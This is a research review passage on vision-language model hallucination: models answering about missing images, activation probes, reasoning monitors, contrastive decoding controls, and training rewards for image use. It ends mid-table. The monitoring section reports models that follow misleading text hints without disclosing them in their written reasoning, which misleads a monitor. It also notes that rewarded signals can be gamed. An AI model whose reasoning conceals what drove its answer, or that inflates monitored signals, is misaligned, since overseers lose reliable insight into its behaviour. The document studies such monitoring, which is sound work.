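A monitor that predicts correctness will pass a correct answer even if the model did not use the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such answers could be common. In its tests, leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, received 200 questions about images with no image attached. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

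Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it never received. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and diagnosed a stroke from a brain scan, though it had received neither picture. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for medical diagnoses 200 times per type of image. Most of its answers were diseases, including some that would need urgent treatment.

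Four models also kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the pictures were missing. That overstates what they can infer from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 44% of MicroVQA, a test about microscope images, without the pictures and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing among the five options would score 20%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the share kept to 57%. The paper's counts imply that Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47 to 55% on three of the benchmarks, even before this correction.

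A model can still top a benchmark using text alone. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% above the radiologists' average. It must have learned regularities in how the questions were written.

Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy on all three benchmarks tested, compared with removing the image without saying so. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model operates differently when it answers as if an image were present than when it has been told there is none, but they say they have not examined its internals. A test that asks a model to guess will therefore miss some questions that the model could answer without the picture.

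None of this shows that models ignore images they do receive. Software can check whether an image arrived, but it is much harder to tell whether the answer would have been the same without it, and why.

### Reading mirages from the activations

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this behaviour inside models that had received the image. They ran each question with and without the image, then labelled the response given with it. They labelled that response mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and not mirage-like if the run without the image produced a statement that the question needed one.

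This label is only a proxy, because the two runs can also agree when the picture simply shows what the model expects.

The researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, then kept questions where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another did not. The probe could then train on pairs with the same picture and nearly the same question. As a control, they trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the responses. These are the accuracies when both methods trained on the pairs, with chance at 50%:

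| Model and benchmark | Words in the response | Probe on the run with the image | Probe on the difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

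The probe on a single run beats the word control, so the activations contain information that the words don't. But the margin is small outside VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, and Ovis had only 18 training samples from MedXpertQA. When the researchers trained on all labelled responses instead of matched pairs, the word control did better than the probe on the pooled benchmarks, by 75.7% to 71.4% for Ovis and 72.8% to 59.0% for Qwen.

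The monitor in the last column requires a second run without the image, and that run also helped determine the label. It looks like the best monitor, but a user who has already done the second run could just compare the two answers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come from two mechanisms. The model may ignore the picture and answer from the wording of the question (textual biases), or it may build a false visual representation and answer from that (spurious images). They suspect that mirages on VQA-RAD come mostly from spurious images, which would make them more alike and easier to detect, while mirages on the other benchmarks come from a mix of the two.

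The question's text helped Ovis on MMMU-Pro but not on VQA-RAD. Replacing the bare prompt "What is the answer?" with the full question typically multiplied its probability of the correct answer by 3.3 on MMMU-Pro and by 0.66 on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini judged that the image was needed for 98% of the mirage-like examples in VQA-RAD, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA. But it also judged that the image was needed for 99% of the VQA-RAD examples that were not mirage-like, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages.

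Separate probes trained on questions that seemed to need the image and questions that didn't were only 58 to 61% accurate, no better than training on both kinds together, which also counts against the split. The researchers call the two mechanisms a hypothesis, and none of their measurements show that the network represents a false image. Activation patching could test for this. If a model answers from a spurious image of a fractured rib, copying the relevant vectors into another run should make the model describe the fracture there too.

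### Does the written reasoning reveal a hint?

For closed models, written reasoning is the closest outsiders can get to an internal signal. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning reveals when text has overridden an image. They paired geometry problems printed entirely inside a picture with a text hint pointing to a wrong option. Some hints cited a professor or the user, and others cited a leaked solution or a line of debugging output.

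The researchers kept problems that a model usually solved without the hint, then sampled ten answers with it and ten without. If a model chose the hinted option in one of ten answers without the hint and six of ten with it, the hint's effect would be 0.5. All the hints except the debugging line consistently made models more likely to choose the wrong option.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then read the reasoning as a monitor. In one version, it was given the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about any hint and judged whether the answer came from the image. Because the picture contained the whole problem, an answer that followed the hint did not come from the image.

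Which monitor worked better depended on the model. Qwen2.5-VL, which has no special training in reasoning, mentioned the hints less often, so the monitor that was given the hint did worse. In one case, the 7-billion-parameter version calculated 55°, which was not an option, and then chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The monitor that checked only whether the model used the image caught the mismatch.

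Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length, mentioned hints more openly, but its long geometric arguments misled the monitor that wasn't told about the hints. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter version correctly derived a length of 2√3, noted that the professor had given a different answer, and chose the professor's. The same monitor judged this answer to be based on the image.

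That failure is partly due to the monitor, which was instructed to reject answers that contradict the reasoning's findings about the image. The contradiction was explicit in the text. But GPT-5.4-mini did about equally well in a smaller check, so replacing the monitor may not be enough. Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which hint to look for. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues report monitor scores that combine missed influences with false alarms, so these scores don't measure the share of influenced answers that disclosed the hint.

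Their other experiments are relevant to when a monitor could give a warning. They interrupted 18 models after each reasoning step and recorded the answer each would give. Under a free-form prompt, at least half of the correct answers from the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B were settled before it wrote any reasoning. In the Thinking version, correct answers settled at a median of step 6, but wrong ones settled at a median of step 1. An answer from the Thinking version that never changes during long reasoning may therefore deserve more suspicion.

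The reasoning can still improve answers. On problems contained in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking corrected 162 of 328 initially wrong answers and changed 16 of 108 initially right answers to wrong ones.

### Removing an object and reading the explanation

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) changes the image instead of the text. An image editor removed one object from each picture. This gave 2,841 pairs from A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need general knowledge, and 2,466 from SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether a statement fits a picture. Eight open models answered for both versions and explained each answer. If removing a backpack changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack.

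The test measures how far the answer probabilities moved:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k \lvert p_k - p'_k \rvert$$

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and that of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the shift is 0.7. The main score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. When models reasoned before answering, the correlation averaged 0.200 on A-OKVQA and 0.129 on SNLI-VE. When they answered first and explained afterwards, it averaged 0.303 and 0.264. All four correlations are weak, but the correlation was higher for explanations written afterwards in all eight models.

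A correlation doesn't show how often an explanation left out what mattered. An estimate is possible for Qwen3.5-9B on SNLI-VE:

| Share of picture pairs | Reasoning first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the object changed the answer | 13.8% | 9.4% |
| The answer changed and no explanation mentioned the object | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Re-editing the picture without removing anything changed the answer | 8.0% | 3.6% |

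The middle row comes from the full set, and the other two rows come from 500 pictures. If the rates carry over, the explanations mentioned the object in roughly 41% of changed answers when the reasoning came first and 57% when the answer came first.

The last row shows that small editing artefacts alone changed almost as many answers as the number that changed with no mention of the object. Artefacts rather than the object may have caused those changes, in which case leaving the object out would not be a failure. The control does not identify which answers changed for this reason, so the true disclosure rate could be much higher than 41%. A manual audit of 141 examples also found errors in the automatic checks: 88% of the edits and 92% of the judgments about mentions were correct.

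### Access, cost and timing

| Monitor | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer | When it can warn | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for correctness | Internal vectors | Almost none after training | As the answer forms | Wrong answers like those in its training data |
| MTRE | Scores for the whole vocabulary | Almost none after training | Within ten tokens | Wrong answers like those in its training data |
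| Agreement among samples | Answers only | About nine more runs | After all the runs | Unstable answers |
| Second run without the image | Answers only | One run | After both runs | Answers that the text could have supplied |
| Mirage probe on one run | Internal vectors | Almost none after training | After the response | Responses that would be similar without the image |
| Monitor that reads the reasoning | Written reasoning | One run of another model | During or after the reasoning | Influences that the text reveals |
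| Object removal | Answers and explanations | An edit, a second run and a judge | After both runs | Explanations that omit what changed the answer |

A warning produced after the model finishes its response can still reach the user in time if the software withholds the response until the check is done. That delay may be acceptable for a one-word answer, but for a long solution the user has to wait until the whole text is generated.

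Only monitors that rely on answers or written text work on closed models. Checking whether repeated samples agree can miss errors caused by a strong prior. Given an image of a three-legged bird, a model with a strong prior for two legs may well answer "two" ten times out of ten. In the tests by Mann and colleagues, about 9% of unanimous answers were wrong. Another check runs the model without the image and flags answers that stay the same. It would probably catch the error about the three-legged bird, but it would also flag every correct answer about an ordinary bird.

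## Do run-time corrections work for the reasons given?

Running the model without the image can help correct an answer as well as check it. Contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of such a run from the model's normal predictions, which is meant to cancel the language prior. Other corrections increase attention to the image or switch off particular attention heads while the model writes.

Each correction also tests the explanation behind it. If an overly strong prior causes hallucination, weakening the prior should help, and an arbitrary change of the same size (a matched control) should not. Without that control, a better score shows that the correction helped but not why.

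### Subtracting the expected answer

Contrastive decoding runs the model twice at every step, once with the real input and once with a distorted one, and combines the scores of each word $w$:

$$z_{\text{new}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{real}}(w) - \alpha\, z_{\text{distorted}}(w)$$

Suppose a model is shown a blue strawberry and gives "red" a score of 2.5 and "blue" a score of 2, so it would answer "red". When shown a picture full of noise, it gives "red" 3 and "blue" 0. If $\alpha = 1$, the new score is 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2 for "red" and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "blue", so the model correctly answers "blue".

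The best-known versions differ in what they distort. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, such as telling the model it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the image tokens that received little attention in the early layers.

All three also apply a plausibility constraint, because subtraction can promote an absurd word that the distorted run scored very low. The constraint discards every word whose probability is below some fraction, usually a tenth, of the top word's.

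This constraint can improve answers without any subtraction. A model can choose its next word by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, or by sampling, which draws a word at random according to the probabilities. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B, asked about a phone that isn't in the image, assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes". Sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so sampling then always gives the right answer.

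### A push towards "yes"

With greedy decoding, the constraint makes no difference to which answer comes first, so any gain must come from the subtraction. Yin and colleagues found that the subtraction mostly turned "no" into "yes":

| Method | "Yes" answers, MSCOCO random | "Yes" answers, GQA adversarial | Accuracy, MSCOCO random | Accuracy, GQA adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.2% | 54.0% | 87.1% | 80.9% |
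| VCD | 46.4% | 63.3% | 88.6% | 78.0% |
| SID | 42.3% | 57.8% | 87.9% | 79.9% |

Half of the correct answers in POPE are "yes", so the push toward "yes" raised accuracy where LLaVA had answered "yes" too rarely and lowered it where LLaVA had answered "yes" too often. Averaged over the three MSCOCO versions of POPE, accuracy was 85.6% with VCD and 85.5% with greedy decoding.

The distorted pictures mostly made the model answer "no" instead of provoking hallucinations as intended. Suppose the model is asked about a microwave that isn't in the picture, and "yes" leads by 0.5 with the original picture while "no" leads by 3 with the distorted one. The subtraction then gives "yes" a lead of 2 × 0.5 + 3 = 4, which strengthens the error.

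As controls, Yin and colleagues tested two changes unrelated to the picture. One added a request to answer "yes" if possible, and the other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the random MSCOCO questions, the second change scored 89.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a point more than VCD. It also beat VCD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, used an even simpler control, adding the same constant to the lead of "yes" over "no" on all 9,000 MSCOCO questions. With the best constant, 0.84, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three contrastive methods.

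They also replaced each method's changes with their average across questions. VCD's accuracy rose by 1.44 points and SID's by 0.54, while ICD's fell by 0.11. Any information about the picture would have to be in the variation between questions, and that variation made VCD and SID less accurate.

This is because VCD pushed false and correct "yes" answers towards "yes" by similar amounts. The average push was 3.32 for false answers and 3.60 for correct ones, and 96.5% of the false answers moved further towards "yes". The size of the push barely separated the two groups (AUROC 0.523). An artificial correction built from a probe for the object's presence reached 0.88, so the test could have detected a selective effect.

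The case against SID is less complete. Its push towards "yes" averaged 1.61 for false answers and 3.11 for correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.691. Bendre and colleagues dismiss the relationship as too weak because it explains under 3% of the variance, but an AUROC of 0.69 would normally correspond to about 3% when, as here, only 7% of the "yes" answers are false. SID may contain some information about the picture that its general push towards "yes" obscures. Adding a tuned constant to SID's scores, as the researchers did for the plain model, would show whether that information is useful.

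### Less randomness in captions

Captions have no "yes" bias to exploit, but most published comparisons use sampling, where the plausibility constraint matters. Bendre and colleagues therefore tested the constraint alone. The table gives the share of captions with an invented object, for 500 photographs:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
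| Sampling with the constraint and VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint and SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

In five of the six comparisons, adding the subtraction to the constraint made the captions worse. The exception, SID on LLaVA, differed by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Greedy decoding was best on all three models. Yin and colleagues had also found that adding VCD or SID to greedy decoding raised the share of captions with invented objects from 21.6% to about 25%.

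On short answers, the constraint explains somewhat less than Yin and colleagues claim. They write that it accounts for nearly all the gains under sampling. Across their nine comparisons on GQA, the constraint alone added 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.0 for VCD, 1.2 for SID and 0.9 for ICD.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the subtraction with random noise of matching mean and spread. With noise matched to VCD, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. With noise matched to SID, the rate was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. The noise was small, so these runs probably differed little from using the constraint alone. They still show that VCD's changes were no better than arbitrary ones of the same size.

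The researchers conclude that the subtraction carries no signal about hallucination, partly because it raised the scores of most invented objects in the models' captions. This evidence is weak because raising a word's score makes it more likely to appear in the caption, so the sample favors words whose scores rose. Their figures for the ten leading candidates at each step avoid this selection effect. VCD hardly distinguished present objects from absent ones, but in all three models SID raised the scores of present objects by an average of 0.3 to 0.7 points more than those of absent objects. Only such differences matter, because adding the same amount to every word's score doesn't affect the output. SID's signal was evidently too weak to produce better captions than greedy decoding.

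### NoLan's defence of subtraction

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, make the case for removing the prior more directly. Their method subtracts predictions made with no picture at all, and it does not use the plausibility constraint. In the stronger version, the weight $\alpha$ depends on how similar the two predictions are:

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(1 + \tanh\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. A small $\gamma$ means the picture had little effect, so the method subtracts more. But the adjustment is modest. At the average divergences Ren and colleagues measured on POPE, $\alpha$ would be about 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones.

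Their main argument for blaming the prior is that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP, correctly identified whether an object was present in 83% of the questions that LLaVA got wrong. But the published precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of those questions, so LLaVA's error was usually to miss an object rather than invent one. Always answering "yes" would have scored almost as well as CLIP did. CLIP recognised only about 15% of the absent objects as absent, which gives little support to the claim that the encoder is correct when the model invents an object.

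NoLan clearly beats sampling on POPE, but its scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO are almost the same as those that Yin and colleagues report for greedy decoding:

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| NoLan, stronger version | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Greedy, from Yin and colleagues | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

The formula itself can make sampling less random. If the text alone favours neither answer, setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the logit lead of the model's preferred answer. Doubling a lead of 1, for example, raises that answer's probability from 73% to 88%. Ren and colleagues found that the entropy of the predictions fell from 0.65 to 0.38 on POPE and from 4.19 to 0.79 on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They interpret this as greater stability, but a method that imitates greedy decoding would also lower entropy.

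NoLan also lowered LLaVA's hallucination rate on the 96 open-ended questions of MMHal-Bench from 76% to 68%, a difference of about eight answers. The NoLan paper does not respond directly to Yin and colleagues, and its main comparisons use sampling as the baseline. Adding NoLan to greedy decoding would better test whether the prior causes the hallucinations.

### Raising attention to the image

PAI (Pay Attention to Image), a 2024 method, increases the attention weights on image tokens. Ren and colleagues describe it as also subtracting the scores of a text-only run, so a gain could come from either change. In their comparison, PAI scored 86.3% on the random MSCOCO questions, slightly below the greedy score in the table.

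Yin, Si and Wang (2025) change only attention in *ClearSight*. In layers 9 to 14, they multiply the match scores between the question and the image tokens by a factor above 1, and reduce the scores for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They do this only in the half of the heads that attend most to the image, because boosting every head can harm the text. They report gains of about 3% on POPE and 7% on MME.

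Their boost multiplies match scores by 1.15, which raises positive scores but lowers negative ones. A patch's score of 2 would become 2.3, and a score of −2 would become −2.3. The method therefore also sharpens the contrast between patches, so its success doesn't show that the model had given the image too little attention overall.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues provide the best control for an attention boost. Their boost worked in layers 5 to 18 but not in later ones, which supports the view that the earlier layers matter for the error. It doesn't show that a shortage of attention caused the error, because extra attention might help even where the original amount was normal. Zohrabi and colleagues also found no shortage at most positions in a caption.

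### What corrections cost

Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time at each step. In *ClearSight*, Yin and colleagues found that this raised the time per caption from 0.46 to 1.09 seconds for LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also report that VCD lowered performance by 5% on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

It is uncertain how much VCD lowers caption quality. *ClearSight* gives the drop on the NoCaps captioning benchmark as 19% in one place and 45% in another. *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, by the same three researchers, reports a fall from 83.8 to 81.2 with greedy decoding, or about 3%.

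Changing attention can do more damage. When Kang and colleagues redirected attention away from sinks in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B stopped producing usable answers.

Steering can also change which kinds of error remain. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that VISTA, a method that steers the model's vectors at every step, reduced hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5. But a larger share of the remaining hallucinations were "snowball" errors, which follow from an earlier mistake. The number of snowball errors didn't necessarily rise. For example, if 30 of 100 errors are snowball errors before the correction and 24 of 60 are after it, their share rises from 30% to 40% while their number falls.

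Their own method intervenes only once, before the model writes anything. It compares vectors from pictures of objects alone with vectors from backgrounds alone, then shifts the stored keys and values of the image tokens towards the object vectors. It makes a similar shift for the text, using captions. In most of the models and decoding settings they tested, the method reduced invented objects more than VISTA did.

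### Removing or weakening heads

Switching off heads is a more specific correction, because switching off other heads instead serves as a control. Liu, Zhong and colleagues used a similar control for larger components. Weakening the components linked to invented objects reduced false claims that an object was present, while weakening random components tended to increase such claims.

The safe range for a correction can be narrow. Rudman and colleagues found that removing three of the heads that copy false counts in Qwen2-VL worked well, but removing ten disrupted the model's writing. Removing the same heads for every prompt also affects prompts whose statements are true and worth following.

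### Warning signs before the wrong noun

A correction that runs all the time can damage text that was already right. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to switch on contrastive decoding only when an error seems about to occur.

Models described 5,000 photographs while their attention was recorded at every word before each noun. A small network was trained to predict from these recordings whether the noun would name an object that was not in the photograph. Its inputs were the visual attention ratio of every head, average attention to the prompt and to the text so far, the balance between text and image, and how spread out attention was. Its AUROC was 0.913 on Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.905 on InternVL3.5-8B.

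Attention to the image before an invented noun was lower in the early layers but higher in the middle and deep ones. Attention was also more spread out, and the average text token received less of it. Position could explain part of this pattern, since a longer caption dilutes attention to each token. Position is especially informative in the training data because Hu and colleagues discarded every real noun that came after the first invented one. But dilution would lower attention to the image, so it can't explain the increase in the middle and deep layers. That increase is further evidence that invented nouns don't result simply from too little attention to the image.

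The correction is less selective than it sounds, since it was active at about 70% of steps. Hu and colleagues therefore compared it with switching contrastive decoding on at random or at regular intervals, also for 70% of steps. These are averages over five contrastive methods on 100 photographs:

| When contrastive decoding was active | Captions with an invented object | Share of real objects mentioned |
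|---|---|---|
| Never (sampling) | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Always | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% of steps | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Regular 70% of steps | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When the detector gave a warning | 32.4% | 44.8% |

The detector's timing evidently mattered, although the sample is small. The result doesn't show that subtracting the prior at those moments caused the improvement. Making sampling less random at risky words might have had the same effect, and switching to greedy decoding after each warning would test this. The baselines were sampling and beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step. On Qwen3-VL-8B, beam search without any correction put an invented object in 30.8% of captions, compared with 29.0 to 31.8% for the five HALMES combinations.

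HALMES in most settings undid about 60% of the harm that constant contrastive decoding had done to individual captions, but it also lost some of the benefits. With VCD on InternVL3.5-8B, the share of real objects mentioned on AMBER fell from 59.2% to 54.9%. The detector also needs retraining for each model, because when it was trained on one of the two models and used on the other, it flagged about a third of the normal segments.

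### Choosing among untouched captions

A detector can also choose the best of several captions without changing how the model writes them, as Zohrabi and colleagues do with HaloProbe. Every candidate is an ordinary output of the model, so the method can't break its grammar or disturb a correct sentence. However, the model has to write several captions, and the user has to wait for all of them.

Choosing among five captions can't remove an invented object that appears in all of them. If half of all captions contained an invented object and the errors were independent, at least one of the five would be clean 97% of the time. But real errors are not independent, and a strong prior may lead the model to mention the same nonexistent microwave in all five.

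Using a detector to select among captions tests the detector, not a theory of what causes hallucination. The matched control would be to choose the shortest caption, because a caption that names fewer objects has fewer chances to include one that isn't in the image. A detector that did no better than this control would add nothing, even if the captions it chose had far fewer invented objects than randomly chosen ones.

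### Which corrections passed a matched control?

| Correction | Matched control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VCD, ICD and SID on yes/no questions | The same constant for every question | Failed |
| VCD and SID on captions | The constraint alone, or random noise | Failed |
| NoLan | Greedy decoding, in another study | No clear advantage |
| Steering towards a decoded vertical direction | The same steering with a blank picture | Mostly failed |
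| Strengthening the direction that encodes a count | Random directions | Passed |
| Raising attention in layers 5–18 | The same change in later layers | Passed |
| Weakening components linked to invented objects | Random components | Passed |
| Timing the correction with HALMES | Random or regular timing | Passed on 100 photographs |

The count experiment most directly supports a mechanism, because strengthening information the model had already encoded made its answers more accurate. The results for attention and for particular components support claims about where in the network an intervention can reduce errors. The HALMES result supports the claim that attention contains signs of an error before the wrong noun appears.

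Experiments that alter pictures or remove attention heads provide evidence, separate from contrastive decoding, that a language prior competes with the image. The failed controls suggest that distorting the picture is a poor way to isolate that prior. For example, a model shown a noisy picture of a kitchen may answer "no" when asked about a microwave, even though its language training makes a microwave likely.

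## Can the signals be used in training?

Run-time corrections don't change the model, whereas training could reduce its need for correction. Researchers have used internal signals in training in three ways: giving more weight to words that depend on the image, rewarding the model for attending to the image, and adding a loss (a penalty that training reduces) computed from internal states. A reward or loss makes the signal a target, so the model may learn to raise the signal without using the image more, and the signal would then stop working as a detector.

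### One reward for a whole solution

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a solution compares it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

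If two of eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training uses that one number to raise or lower the probability of every token in the solution. A correct answer guessed from the language prior therefore gets the same advantage as one read from the diagram. Within a solution, the word "therefore" also gets the same advantage as the angle it follows from.

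### Learning from the words that need the image

Huang and colleagues use visual dependency to distribute this credit more selectively. Their method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a problem with the real image.
2. The method measures every token's dependency, using a copy of the image with random patches blacked out.
3. The method averages these scores over each solution and multiplies the solution's advantage by a factor that starts at 0.9 and rises with the average.
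4. Only the 40% of tokens with the highest dependency in each solution contribute to the update.

The factor in the third step also multiplies negative advantages, so VPPO penalizes a wrong solution that depends heavily on the image more than one that ignores the image. This creates less incentive to inflate the measure than a direct reward for dependency would.

On eight benchmarks, mostly mathematics and logic, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 38.3% before training, 55.0% after training with DAPO (a refined version of GRPO) and 57.5% after training with VPPO. For the 32B model, the averages were 57.0%, 63.5% and 64.6%. The paper's headline gain of 19.2 points compares VPPO with the untrained 7B model, and ordinary reinforcement learning with DAPO accounts for 16.7 of those points.

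The ablations on the 7B model are more informative, because one of them is a matched control:

| Tokens used for learning | Solutions reweighted? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All (DAPO) | No | 55.0% |
| Random 40% | No | 54.8% |
| The 40% where the model was least certain | No | 55.7% |
| The 40% with the highest dependency | No | 57.1% |
| All | Yes | 56.3% |
| The 40% with the highest dependency | Yes | 57.5% |

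Learning from fewer tokens didn't help by itself, so the choice of tokens matters. More training time doesn't explain the gain either, since DAPO stayed at 55.0% when it ran for as long as VPPO.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the rise in the written token's probability alone, the average fell to 50.3%, well below ordinary training. This simpler score also favours words that the image supports. Huang and colleagues suggest that it misses changes in the rest of the distribution, but such a large drop means that learning from words the image supports does not fully explain why VPPO works.

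Ye and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing cutoff with graded weights in Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO). They compress each token's dependency with a logarithm and rescale it within the solution, so that the lowest score $I_t$ is 0 and the highest is 1. The weight is then

$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} I_t / 0.4 & \text{if } I_t < 0.4 \\ 1 + 2\,\dfrac{I_t - 0.4}{0.6} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

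A final rescaling makes the weights average 1. For four tokens with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, it changes the weights from 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 3 to 0, 0.27, 0.53 and 3.2. The solution's total credit stays the same, but most of it goes to one token. The top token in every solution scores 1, even if the solution as a whole hardly depends on the image.

PGPO averaged 54.7% on the 7B model and 46.0% on the 3B model, compared with 54.1% and 45.3% for VPPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving less weight to words with low dependency. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, the 3B model scored 58.8% with DAPO, 59.0% when Ye and colleagues only boosted high scores, 60.3% when they only suppressed low ones, and 62.1% when they did both. Huang and colleagues had found that a different set of graded weights worked worse than their cutoff, so the exact form of the weights matters.

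Two other groups have trained models with VPPO for comparison with their own methods: *Faithful-MR1* (2026) and Cho and colleagues. This makes it possible to check the gain outside the original study:

| Study | Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 7B | 55.0% (DAPO) | 57.5% |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | 52.7% (DAPO) | 54.1% |
| Ye and colleagues | 3B | 43.8% (DAPO) | 45.3% |
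| *Faithful-MR1* | 7B | 47.9% (GRPO) | 49.5% |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 3B | 39.6% (GRPO) | 40.8% |
| Cho and colleagues | 7B | 42.0% (GRPO) | 42.0% |
| Cho and colleagues | 3B | 35.2% (GRPO) | 35.4% |

In two of the three other studies, the gain is a little over half its original size. It nearly disappears in the third, but Cho and colleagues trained on only 2,101 geometry problems for 16 updates in that study, which may be too few for a more selective learning signal to matter. All seven comparisons use Qwen2.5-VL.

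### Rewarding attention

The method in *Faithful-MR1* rewards attention directly, but only at words that need the image. Its training examples come with boxes around the evidence for the answer, drawn by Gemini 3 Flash. During reinforcement learning, the method masks the boxed regions and measures how far each token's distribution shifts. Tokens with a large shift count as vision-dependent. It then compares the attention that the two groups of tokens pay to the image:

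$$g = \frac{\text{average attention to the image at vision-dependent tokens}}{\text{average attention to the image at other tokens}}$$

A solution earns an extra reward if $g$ is above 2 and its final answer is correct, so a wrong solution gains nothing by attending to the image. But $g$ can rise either because the first average increases or because the second decreases. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.20, $g$ is 1.5 and a correct solution gets no extra reward. It would get the reward if the first average rose above 0.40, but also if the second fell to 0.14.

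Before this stage, the model goes through fine-tuning with a loss on attention. It processes a special token ahead of its solution, and the loss trains that token to put a share $s$ of its attention on the boxed regions in the last four layers:

$$L = -0.8 \ln s - 0.2 \ln (1 - s)$$

This is smallest when $s$ is 0.8.

On seven benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 47.9% with GRPO alone and 48.6% when it was first fine-tuned on the same examples. The attention loss raised the average to 49.2%, and the attention reward raised it to 51.3%, so the reward contributed most.

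Putting too much weight on attention in training made the 3B model less robust on DynaMath, which varies the picture in each problem. Robustness here is the share of problems solved in all ten variants divided by average accuracy. A moderate weight on the attention loss raised robustness by 3.3 points, and a moderate weight on the attention reward raised it by 1.6. A high weight on either lowered it below its level with no weight. This fits the idea that attention is a useful guide to image use until training raises it too far, but the results don't show how the model used the extra attention.

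The paper also checks whether the trained models use what they see. In 788 solutions to problems whose key facts appear only in the diagram, Gemini 3 Flash judged which facts each solution stated correctly, and which of those it then used:

| Model | Facts stated correctly | Stated facts that were used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
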